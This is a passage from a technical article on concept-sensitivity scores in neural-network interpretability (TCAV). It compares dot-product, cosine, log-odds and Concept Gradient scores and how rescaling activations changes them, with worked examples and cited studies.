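$$\text{mean of } \|g\|\cos\theta \;=\; (\text{mean of } \|g\|)\times(\text{mean of } \cos\theta) \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}(\|g\|, \cos\theta)$$

The mean gradient length here is 4.02. For A, the mean length times the mean cosine is 1.6, and the covariance is 1.8 because the photograph with the long gradient is the one whose gradient points towards A. For B, the figures are 2.8 and −1.8. If gradient length were unrelated to direction, both covariances would be zero, and the mean dot product and the mean cosine would rank the concepts in the same order.

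This also gives a quick check. Let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the gradient lengths divided by their mean, and let $d$ be the difference between the two concepts' cosines at each input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two means can rank the concepts in opposite orders only if

$$\kappa \times (\text{standard deviation of } d) > |\text{mean of } d|$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is 1.06, and $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.84 and a mean of −0.30. A reversal is possible because $\kappa$ times the standard deviation is 0.89, which is larger than the size of the mean. If the gradient lengths had varied by only 10%, that product would have been 0.08, and the same cosines could not have produced a reversal.

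### Confident predictions

One common reason for gradients to differ in length is that the network is surer of some predictions than others. A two-class network often has a single logit $z$, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The probability's gradient points the same way as the logit's but gets shorter as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Networks are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ when $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss is $-(1-p)\nabla z$, so it also shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. The table gives the scores for a zebra image whose logit gradient is $(2, 1)$, using the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$. The loss's sign is reversed so that a positive score favours "zebra".

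| Probability of "zebra" | Dot product, logit | Dot product, probability | Dot product, minus the loss | Cosine, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

An average of the probability scores gives the photograph at 0.5 about 25 times the weight of the one at 0.99, so it mainly describes zebras that the network is unsure about. An average of the loss scores gives more weight to zebras that the network gets wrong. An average of the cosines gives all four photographs the same weight.

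This argument for the cosine is good but narrower than it seems. At a probability of 0.99, a small step towards stripes changes the probability very little, and an analyst who wants to know whether stripes could change the decision needs to know this. The problem also disappears if the analyst differentiates the logit instead of the probability, as Kim and colleagues do in their definition.

### More than two classes

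With more classes, the choice of output changes the direction of the gradient as well as its length. A softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the derivative of class $c$'s probability, which rearranges to

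$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,(\nabla z_c - r), \qquad r = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,\nabla z_k$$

The factor in front is the same as in the two-class case. The new term $r$ is the average gradient of the rival classes' logits, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each rival. A step towards stripes raises the probability of "zebra" only if it raises the zebra logit more than it raises the logits of the likely alternatives. The same is true of a two-class network with a separate logit for each class, where $r$ is the gradient of the other class's logit.

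Suppose the CAV for stripes is $(1, 0)$ and two photographs have the same logit gradients, $(2, 1)$ for zebra, $(3, 0)$ for tiger and $(0, 1)$ for horse. The network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6 in both, and the photographs differ only in which class it ranks second.

| | Probably a tiger otherwise | Probably a horse otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of zebra, tiger, horse | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
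| Dot product, zebra logit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cosine, zebra logit | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dot product, zebra probability | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cosine, zebra probability | −0.32 | 0.98 |

In the first photograph, more stripes would raise the zebra logit but lower the probability of "zebra", because they would raise the tiger logit even more. The sensitivity therefore has a different sign for the logit than for the probability, so the TCAV score can differ too. Normalising the gradient doesn't fix this, because it leaves each sign the same.

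Lerma and Lucas prove a further weakness of the logit. Adding the same function $t$ of the activations to every logit adds $\nabla t$ to each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $e^t$ cancels in the softmax. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds a function of one corner of the last pooling layer to every logit of an image classifier. This badly distorted the heatmaps made from logits but didn't change those made from probabilities.

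The same trick would work on TCAV. Let $v$ be the unit-length CAV for any concept, and add $t = \lambda\, v \cdot a$ to every logit, where $a$ is the activation and $\lambda$ is a large number. Every dot-product score for that concept rises by $\lambda$, every cosine moves towards 1, and the TCAV score becomes 1 for every class, although the network's predictions don't change. A milder version can occur without an attacker. If sharper focus raises every logit about equally, logit-based scores will make focus appear to support every class. Testing the concept on a few unrelated classes is an easy way to catch this.

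One output avoids both problems. The log-odds of class $c$, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, has the gradient $\nabla z_c - r$. This points the same way as the probability's gradient, so it accounts for the rivals and isn't affected by a shared term. It also lacks the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, so high confidence alone doesn't shrink the dot product. An analyst can compute it directly from the logits as

$$z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

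For a network with a single logit and a sigmoid, the log-odds is just that logit.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, except in methods where the vanishing gradient of a confident prediction causes trouble. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is $\nabla p_c$ divided by $p_c$. In their example, this made almost no visible difference to Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the gradient at one input, but it did affect RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of inputs. This is expected from the identity, since dividing by $p_c$ changes only the gradient's length, which doesn't affect comparisons within one input but does affect a sum over several.

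It is less clear how often the direction changes a lot in practice. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching result for heatmaps, that a Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's logit map and those of its rivals. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods performed quite differently on logits and on probabilities, but the difference narrowed as the number of classes grew. This is plausibly because many rivals with unrelated gradients average out to a short $r$. If so, the number of likely rivals matters more than the number of classes. For example, an image of a zebra that the network might mistake only for a tiger has one likely rival, even if the network has many classes.

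### What TCAV software differentiates

The definition of TCAV and its original code take the gradient of different outputs. According to PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the reference page for another implementation, the official code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss of the target class. A user in the forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays* quotes the relevant function from Kim's code. A comment in the function explains that the gradient points in the direction that decreases the class's probability, so the function counts a photograph as positive when the dot product is below zero.

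The reversed sign is harmless if the code handles it consistently. Lerma and Lucas show that, for a correctly classified input, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability $p_c$ divided by $-p_c$. The official code therefore computes the TCAV score of the probability. With one logit and a sigmoid, this equals the score in the paper's definition, but with several classes it may not, as the tiger example shows. A replication that uses logits can therefore give a different score from the official code without containing a bug.

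Other libraries vary in which quantity they differentiate. Xplique, an explanation library, uses the class logit. PyTorch Concepts does too if the part of the network it receives ends in logits, but its documentation suggests passing in minus the loss to reproduce the official behaviour. InterpretDL lets the user choose between the loss, the logits and the probabilities. Captum differentiates whatever the network returns, so adding a softmax layer to the end of a model changes the score.

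A loss can also introduce an arbitrary scale. If the code averages the loss over a batch of 50 photographs, each photograph's gradient and dot-product score are a fiftieth of the size they would be if the loss were computed for that photograph alone. Summing the loss avoids this, and the cosine isn't affected either way.

*CEBaB* also had to relate logits to probabilities. Its benchmark measures real effects as differences between probabilities, while its version of TCAV uses the gradients of logits. Applying tanh puts the scores in the same range as probability differences, but it doesn't convert logit sensitivities into probability changes, because the result doesn't depend on how confident the prediction was. For example, a logit sensitivity of 2.0 becomes 0.96 in every row of the confidence table.

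### Very small gradients

The cosine has a drawback too, because it gives equal weight to photographs where the network's output barely responds to anything and photographs where it responds strongly. The gradient's direction is also least reliable when the gradient is small.

Suppose the computed gradient is $g + e$, where $e$ is an error. The dot-product score is then wrong by at most $\|e\|$, whatever the length of $g$. The error in the cosine is roughly $\|e\|/\|g\|$ at worst, so it grows as the gradient shrinks. If $e$ has length 0.001 and is at right angles to $g$, the computed direction is off by less than a hundredth of a degree when $g$ has length 10, and by 45 degrees when $g$ has length 0.001. An input with the shorter gradient has almost no effect on an average of dot products, but it has as much weight as any other input in an average of cosines.

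With softmax outputs, this can become a serious error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens when a logit leads its rivals by about 17. The computed derivative of the probability with respect to the class's own logit is then zero, while the tiny derivatives with respect to the rival logits stay nonzero. In the zebra example, with horse as the only serious rival, the true direction is $(2, 1) - (0, 1) = (2, 0)$, which has a cosine of 1 with stripes. The computed direction is the reverse of the horse gradient, $(0, -1)$, which has a cosine of 0, even though the dot product is off by less than a ten-millionth. The loss has the same problem, and the log-odds formula avoids it because it never computes $p_c$.

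When the gradient is exactly zero, the dot-product score is zero and the cosine is undefined. Software that adds a small constant to the denominator returns zero for the cosine. The TCAV score then counts the input as not positive, the same as an input whose logit the concept lowers. Schnoor and colleagues instead give such an input a neutral value of one half.

They also propose a normalisation that clarifies when the cosine is a sensible choice. They divide each input's score by the standard deviation it would have if the analyst drew new examples and estimated the CAV again, which is $\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma\, g}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the CAV, and then turn the result into a soft count. If the noise in the CAV has the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, the standard deviation is $s\|g\|$ and the result is

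$$\frac{\|w\|\,\|g\|\cos\theta}{s\,\|g\|} = \frac{\|w\|}{s}\cos\theta$$

For a given concept, this is the cosine times a constant. On that assumption, a small cosine means that the sign of the score is uncertain, whatever the gradient's length. But the assumption is a strong one, because a difference of means is noisiest in the directions in which the activations vary most. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the first activation and 1 in the second, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the same cosine with a CAV along $(1, 1)$, but the first score is only half as many standard deviations from zero. The calculation also leaves out errors in the gradient itself, which make the cosine unreliable for very small gradients.

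### A comparison on bird photographs

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, compared the normalisations on an Inception v3 network trained to recognise 200 bird species. Their method replaces the fixed CAV with the gradient of a separate concept model, which may be nonlinear, so the concept's direction can vary from one input to the next. The concepts were 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. For each picture, they ranked the attributes by score and measured recall@30, the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30.

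The version published at the ICLR conference, by Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Gradients*, repeats the comparison with much lower figures:

| Score | Preprint, recall@30 | Published, recall@30 | Published, recall@40 | Published, recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inner product | 0.9818 | 0.601 | 0.718 | 0.801 |
| Concept gradient scaled to length one | 0.9822 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.799 |
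| Cosine | 0.9822 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Raw inner product divided by the concept gradient's squared length | 0.9822 | 0.612 | 0.718 | 0.790 |

The published version doesn't explain the drop. A likely cause is that the preprint used attribute labels set by majority vote within each species, while the published per-picture test uses each picture's own relevant attributes. These numbers also can't come from the published formula for recall, which divides by the length of the list. If they did, going from 40 attributes to 50 would add almost 11 correct ones in ten places. The figures make sense as ordinary recall.

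Bai and colleagues conclude in both versions that gradient lengths in trained networks are "well-behaved" and that normalisation seldom matters. The results support only part of this. The second and third rows agree to the last digit because all 112 attributes share the picture's gradient, so dividing by its length can't change their order. The two rows would have matched however much gradient lengths varied between pictures. The published version adds a recall for whole species, which is 0.783 at 30 for all four scores. These also had to agree, because the scores are counts of positive signs.

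The experiment also tested normalisation on the concept side, where it had little effect. The published recalls differ by at most 0.011, and no version has the highest recall at every list length. Replacing the nonlinear concept model with an ordinary CAV made a larger difference, lowering the best recall@30 from 0.612 to 0.556. But Bai and colleagues trained all their concept models the same way from the same network, which probably made the lengths similar. CAVs from separately fitted classifiers may vary more in length.

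Testing the gradient side would require comparing different inputs, or averaging over inputs before ranking the concepts. Bai and colleagues average over inputs in a study of 1,700 heart attack patients, scoring how much each complication contributes to a predicted death. But they don't report an average cosine, so the study can't settle the question.

Research on tracing a model's outputs back to its training data offers some indirect evidence. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested several ways of finding training examples similar to a given input, and the cosine between loss gradients performed best. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, chose the cosine for a similar task in a language model, because gradient lengths vary between examples and a long gradient can dominate a dot product. They also credit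 the dot product with approximating how much a training step on one example changes the loss on another.

This evidence applies less directly to concept sensitivity than it seems to. When a search ranks training examples for one query, the query's length is fixed and cannot affect the order, but the candidates' lengths can. When an analyst ranks concepts at one input, the candidates are the CAVs, which TCAV already scales to length one, so the dot product and the cosine give the same order. Ranking photographs by their sensitivity to one concept is a closer parallel, because the gradients vary in length. A few photographs with long gradients can fill the top of a dot-product list, and whether that is a fault depends on whether the analyst wants the photographs whose output would change most.

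The dot-product score of the log-odds is a reasonable default for a class average because it keeps the size of the effect and doesn't shrink when the network is confident. The mean cosine takes almost no extra computation and is worth reporting too, along with the spread of the gradient lengths. If the two means rank the concepts differently, the photographs with the longest gradients are worth checking first, since one unusual photograph can reverse the order.

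## How rescaling activations changes both scores

The dot-product and cosine scores depend on lengths and angles in activation space, which depend on the scale of each activation. An engineer can change these scales without changing the network's predictions, for example by dividing a layer's first activation by 100 and multiplying every weight the next layer applies to it by 100. The gradient's first entry is then 100 times as large, which changes the gradient's length and usually its direction.

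The same is true of much more general changes. If the next layer starts by multiplying the activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$(WA^{-1})(Aa) = Wa$$

so replacing $a$ with $Aa$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ has no effect on the output.

### How much freedom a network has

Many image networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after each layer. Multiplying by a positive number has the same effect before a ReLU as after it, so adjusting the weights on either side can rescale each activation by its own positive number without changing the network's output. Mixing two activations usually requires an extra matrix after the ReLU.

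In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, how freely activations can be transformed without changing what the model computes depends on where the analyst reads them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that an attention head uses its query and key vectors only through their dot products. In standard attention, any invertible matrix applied to the queries therefore cancels out if the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose. Angles between keys can change a lot while the model computes the same function. This particular change doesn't affect angles in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

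Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the activations of a hidden layer by an invertible matrix in each of two small trained networks, and corrected the final classifier so that every prediction stayed the same. The cosine between the activations of two inputs changed by 0.13 on average in the network that classifies handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in the one that classifies small photographs. In the second network, stretching some directions 20 times as much as others gave 37% of the inputs a different nearest neighbour. These are cosines between activations, not between gradients and CAVs, but the same algebra applies to both.

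Recommender systems often predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that some training objectives let each entry of the item vectors shrink by any factor if the matching entry of the user vectors grows by the same factor. This rescaling changes the cosines between items without changing the predictions. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one allowed rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

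A fair objection is that training settles on one set of weights. In the linear models that Steck and colleagues analyse, the freedom to rescale disappears if the training penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay applies to each layer of a deep network. But they leave open whether the resulting scale is a good one for measuring similarity, and they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's geometry is a fact about that network, but they require the geometry to be stable across training runs before claiming anything more general.

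*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that the training objective is at fault, and that keeping the vectors at length one during training removes the freedom to rescale them. Normalising them after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary scales have already affected the angles. A cosine score computed on an ordinary hidden layer normalises the vectors only after training.

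### Displacements and rates of change

A CAV and a gradient are both lists of $m$ numbers, but they can respond to a change of units in opposite ways. For example, suppose you walk 2 kilometres and the temperature falls by 6 degrees per kilometre. In metres, the distance is 1,000 times larger, at 2,000, and the rate is 1,000 times smaller, at 0.006 degrees per metre. Their product is 12 degrees in either unit.

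A displacement is a step in activation space, like the walk. The difference of means is a displacement, because it is one average activation minus another. If every activation $a$ becomes $Aa$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$. A gradient is a rate of change, like the fall in temperature, and it becomes $A^{-\top}g$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Their product doesn't change:

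$$(A^{-\top}g)\cdot(Av) = g^{\top}A^{-1}Av = g\cdot v$$

A classifier's weights, like a gradient, are rates of change. Each weight is the rate at which the classifier's output rises with one activation. If the activations are multiplied by $A$, the weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same output as before. The gradient changes in the same way, so the rescaling doesn't cancel in the dot product of the gradient and the weights.

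The example of false sensitivity from the section on estimating the CAV shows the consequences. The gradient was $(1, -1)$ everywhere, the concept moved the activation along $(1, 1)$, and a well-fitted classifier had weights proportional to $(3, 1)$. Now double the first activation:

| | Original units | First activation doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
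| Classifier weights | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Gradient · difference of means | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient · classifier weights | 2 | −0.25 |

The TCAV score computed from the classifier's CAV falls from 1 to 0, even though the network, the concept and the classifier's decisions don't change. The difference of means correctly gives a product of zero in both columns. For any network, the sign of this product stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates, so a TCAV score computed from a difference of means also stays the same. This is another reason to prefer the difference of means for sensitivity scores.

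The sizes of the scores are less robust, because the lengths of the CAV and the gradient depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 divides the dot-product score by 10 but doesn't affect the cosine. Multiplying different activations by different numbers generally changes both scores.

In practice, classifier weights don't follow the rule exactly, because the usual penalty on their length makes the fit depend on the units, as Yao and colleagues note. If a change of units makes an activation's values smaller, the classifier needs a larger weight to give the same output, and the penalty discourages larger weights.

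### Deriving the Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues designed Concept Gradient to remove the dependence on units. It measures how much the logit changes per unit of the concept, instead of per unit of distance in activation space. This requires a concept model, a function $c(a)$ that gives the amount of the concept present in an activation $a$.

With a single activation, the chain rule gives the answer directly. If the logit $y$ rises by 6 for each unit of the activation and the concept rises by 3, the logit rises by 2 for each unit of the concept:

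$$\frac{dy}{dc} = \frac{dy}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{dc} = \frac{dy/da}{dc/da}$$

With many activations, there are many ways to raise the concept by the same small amount $\epsilon$. Let $q$ be the concept's gradient, the vector of rates at which $c$ changes with each activation. A small step $\delta$ raises the concept by $q\cdot\delta$, so any step with $q\cdot\delta = \epsilon$ will do. Each of these steps consists of the shortest one,

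$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{q}{\|q\|^2}$$

plus some movement at right angles to $q$, which leaves the concept unchanged but may change the logit. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest step, on the grounds that an explanation of "colour" shouldn't involve a simultaneous change of shape. The logit then changes by $g\cdot\delta$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the Concept Gradient:

$$\mathrm{CG} = \frac{g\cdot q}{\|q\|^2}$$

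The length of $q$ appears twice. Dividing by it once scales the direction to length one, as in the dot-product score. Dividing again converts distance into units of the concept, since a step of length one along $q$ raises the concept by $\|q\|$.

For a linear classifier, $q$ is the weight vector $w$, so the Concept Gradient is the dot-product score divided by $\|w\|$. This is useful only if the concept has a meaningful unit. If the concept model predicts wing length in centimetres, the result is in logits per centimetre. If it is a classifier trained on striped and random photographs, the unit is one point of the classifier's output, whose scale depends on the strength of the regularization penalty and on how well the two groups separate.

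Bai and colleagues tested the formula on a small network that learned $y = 0.3633\,c_0 + 0.2271\,c_1$, where each concept was the sine of a multiple of one input. The two coefficients are the concepts' true effects. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the Concept Gradient and 0.035 for the dot-product score at its best layer. They attribute the gap to the CAV's assumption that concepts are linear. The score's units must have contributed too, because a dot-product score is measured per unit of activation distance and need not equal either coefficient, even for a linear concept.

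### A layer where both scores give the wrong order

Another example from Bai and colleagues isolates the effect of rescaling. A network has two inputs and computes $y = 0.1x_0 + x_1$. The concepts are the inputs, so their true effects are 0.1 and 1. A hidden layer stores the inputs as $h_0 = 0.01x_0$ and $h_1 = x_1$, and the next layer multiplies $h_0$ by 100 to undo the scaling.

In terms of the hidden layer, $y = 10h_0 + h_1$, so its gradient is $(10, 1)$. The first concept is $100h_0$, with gradient $(100, 0)$, and the second is $h_1$, with gradient $(0, 1)$.

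| | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dot-product score at the input | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cosine score at the input | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| Dot-product score at the hidden layer | 10 | 1 |
| Cosine score at the hidden layer | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| Concept Gradient at the hidden layer | 0.1 | 1 |

At the hidden layer, both scores rank the less important concept first. Using the cosine doesn't correct the order, because both concepts are compared with the same gradient. The scores are accurate for distances in the hidden layer, but they misstate the concepts' effects because a step of length one along $h_0$ changes the first input by 100. The Concept Gradient recovers 0.1 and 1 because dividing by the squared length accounts for this factor of 100.

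The correction works here because each concept depends on a single activation. It can fail when a concept depends on several. Keep the same hidden layer, but let the output be $x_0 - x_1$ and the concept $x_0 + x_1$. At the input, the Concept Gradient is $(1 \times 1 - 1 \times 1)/2 = 0$. At the hidden layer, the gradient is $(100, -1)$ and the concept's gradient is $(100, 1)$, so the result is

$$\frac{100 \times 100 - 1 \times 1}{100^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9999}{10001} \approx 1$$

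The shortest step that raises the concept differs between the two layers. At the input, it raises $x_0$ and $x_1$ equally, and their effects on the output cancel. At the hidden layer, moving $h_0$ is so much more efficient that the shortest step hardly changes $x_1$. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the representation and leave a representation-independent version to future work.

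The raw inner product of the gradient with a displacement avoids the problem. If adding the concept to an input raises both $x_0$ and $x_1$ by 1, the hidden layer moves by $(0.01, 1)$. The inner product there is $100 \times 0.01 - 1 = 0$, the same as at the input layer.

The table compares these quantities under three kinds of change. It assumes that a classifier's weights transform exactly as a rate of change.

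| Quantity | Rotating the activations | One scale for all activations | Different scales for different activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient · difference of means | same | same | same |
| TCAV score, difference of means | same | same | same |
| TCAV score, classifier weights | same | same | can differ |
| Cosine score | same | same | can differ |
| Concept Gradient, one concept | same | same | can differ |
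| Dot-product score | same | differs | can differ |

Bai and colleagues suspect that a scale difference as extreme as 100 rarely occurs in well-trained networks, but doubling one activation was enough to reverse the TCAV score in the earlier example.

### Scoring many concepts together

The Concept Gradient also has a joint version, which estimates the effect of each concept while the others stay fixed. If $Q$ is the matrix whose columns are the concept gradients, the joint scores are $Q^{\dagger}g$, where $Q^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. When the columns are independent, these scores are the coefficients of the combination of concept gradients closest to $g$. The individual and joint versions differ in the same way as a separate regression on each variable differs from one regression on all of them.

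On the preprint's test with 112 bird attributes, described in the previous section, Bai and colleagues found very different recalls for the two versions:

| Length of list | Individual | Joint | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9822 | 0.3146 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.9983 | 0.4121 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.9999 | 0.5053 | 0.45 |

The last column gives the average recall of a random ranking, which is the list length divided by 112. The joint version's recall is barely higher.

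The joint version can produce unintuitive scores. For example, let $y = x_0 + x_1$, with the concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Scored individually, the concepts get 1 and $1.1/1.01 \approx 1.09$ (Bai and colleagues give 1.01 for the second, apparently by mistake). Scored jointly, they get −9 and 10, because $y = -9c_0 + 10c_1$. The first score is negative because raising $c_0$ by 1 while keeping $c_1$ fixed raises $x_0$ by 1 and lowers $x_1$ by 10, so the output falls by 9.

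The −9 is correct, but it measures something few people would want to know. Bird attributes overlap in much the same way, and when two concepts are nearly the same, a small error in either gradient can cause a large error in both joint scores. The joint scores may still describe the network accurately despite their low recall, because the test compares them with a list of the attributes a bird has, and an attribute that is present can still have a negative effect when the others are held fixed.

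The joint version has the advantage that its coefficients are the same in all coordinates if the gradient is exactly a combination of the concepts' gradients. This is because every vector in the equation transforms in the same way. In the example, $y = -9c_0 + 10c_1$ holds whatever the units of $x_0$ and $x_1$. But 112 concepts are unlikely to account for the whole gradient in a layer with thousands of activations.

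### Taking the scale from the data

Another solution is to measure lengths relative to how much the activations vary, by changing the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that also defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one inner product, and any symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues gives another, $u^{\top}Mv$. If $M$ is computed from the data, it can change with the units and cancel their effect.

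The natural choice is based on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, which becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$ when the activations become $Aa$. For two displacements, $u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$ stays the same. For two rates of change, it is $u^{\top}\Sigma v$ that stays the same. A gradient and a displacement need no matrix for their product, but each needs its own matrix for its length, so a cosine score that doesn't depend on the coordinates is

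$$\frac{g\cdot v}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma\,g}\;\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}}$$

This score always lies between −1 and 1. In the example with effects 0.1 and 1, suppose the two inputs are independent and each has variance 1. At the hidden layer, $\Sigma$ has variances 0.0001 and 1, and raising $x_0$ by 1 moves the activations by $(0.01, 0)$. The score for the first concept is then $0.1/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.0995$, the same as the ordinary cosine at the input.

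Cain describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which multiplies the activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in every direction. In the digit network, the variances before whitening ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so the standard deviation was about 50 times as large in some directions as in others.

Whitening makes the score independent of the network's units but dependent on the data, because a different set of photographs has a different covariance. It also magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, where noise may dominate. Most directions can be of this kind. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model with 8,192 activations per layer and found that the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. If there are fewer photographs than activations, $\Sigma$ has no inverse unless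 the analyst adjusts it.

The first square root in the formula is much easier to use. It is the standard deviation of $g\cdot a$ over the photographs, so computing it takes one dot product per photograph and no matrix inverse. If the CAV is a difference of means, dividing its raw inner product with $g$ by this standard deviation gives a score that does not depend on the coordinates. Schnoor and colleagues normalise with the covariance of the CAV instead. For a difference of means, this covariance transforms in the same way, so their score does not depend on the coordinates either.

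### The causal inner product

In a language model, the inner product can instead come from the vocabulary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the model's last step, which turns the text so far into a context vector $\lambda$ and gives each possible next word $y$, with vector $\gamma(y)$, a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and the context vector by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability the same, so training alone can't determine the right inner product.

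To choose an inner product, they require the directions of any two causally separable concepts to be orthogonal. An inner product that meets this requirement is called a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, English/French and male/female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not separable.

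Finding such an inner product from the definition would take reliable directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, doesn't help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options to a family with one free number per dimension. They have no principle for setting these numbers and choose the simplest option, setting them all to 1, which gives

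$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. This is the whitening formula for displacements, applied to words instead of activations, and it doesn't depend on the coordinates. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses it in this form to study how languages interact inside a model.

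The causal inner product also converts rates of change into steps that can be added to the context vector $\lambda$. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$, so the difference between the two word vectors is the rate at which the log-odds change with $\lambda$. Adding this difference to $\lambda$ could also change the language or the capitalisation. Multiplying the concept's direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ should give a step that changes only the intended concept.

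Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related concepts, such as verb forms, were less so. Adding the converted male-to-female step to the context vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In another example, the same step raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but kept the log-odds of "King" over "king" about the same.

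The steering results are better evidence for the method than the orthogonality is. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The method has a more basic limit for measuring concept sensitivity, because its formula relies on the word vectors at the model's output. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where analysts usually compute CAVs, to future work.

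### The Mahalanobis cosine

The Mahalanobis cosine compares two linear classifiers, usually called probes in research on language models. For the weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on the data of interest. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on that data, so it can't depend on the coordinates. The more familiar Mahalanobis distance uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ because it compares points. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain that probes need $\Sigma$ because weights and data transform inversely.

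They used the Mahalanobis cosine to predict whether a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. For each pair of datasets, they computed the Mahalanobis cosine between the two datasets' probes and measured the first probe's AUROC on held-out examples from the second dataset. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine. Across other layers, two smaller models and two more subject areas, the Mahalanobis cosine's $R^2$ was at least 0.93, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

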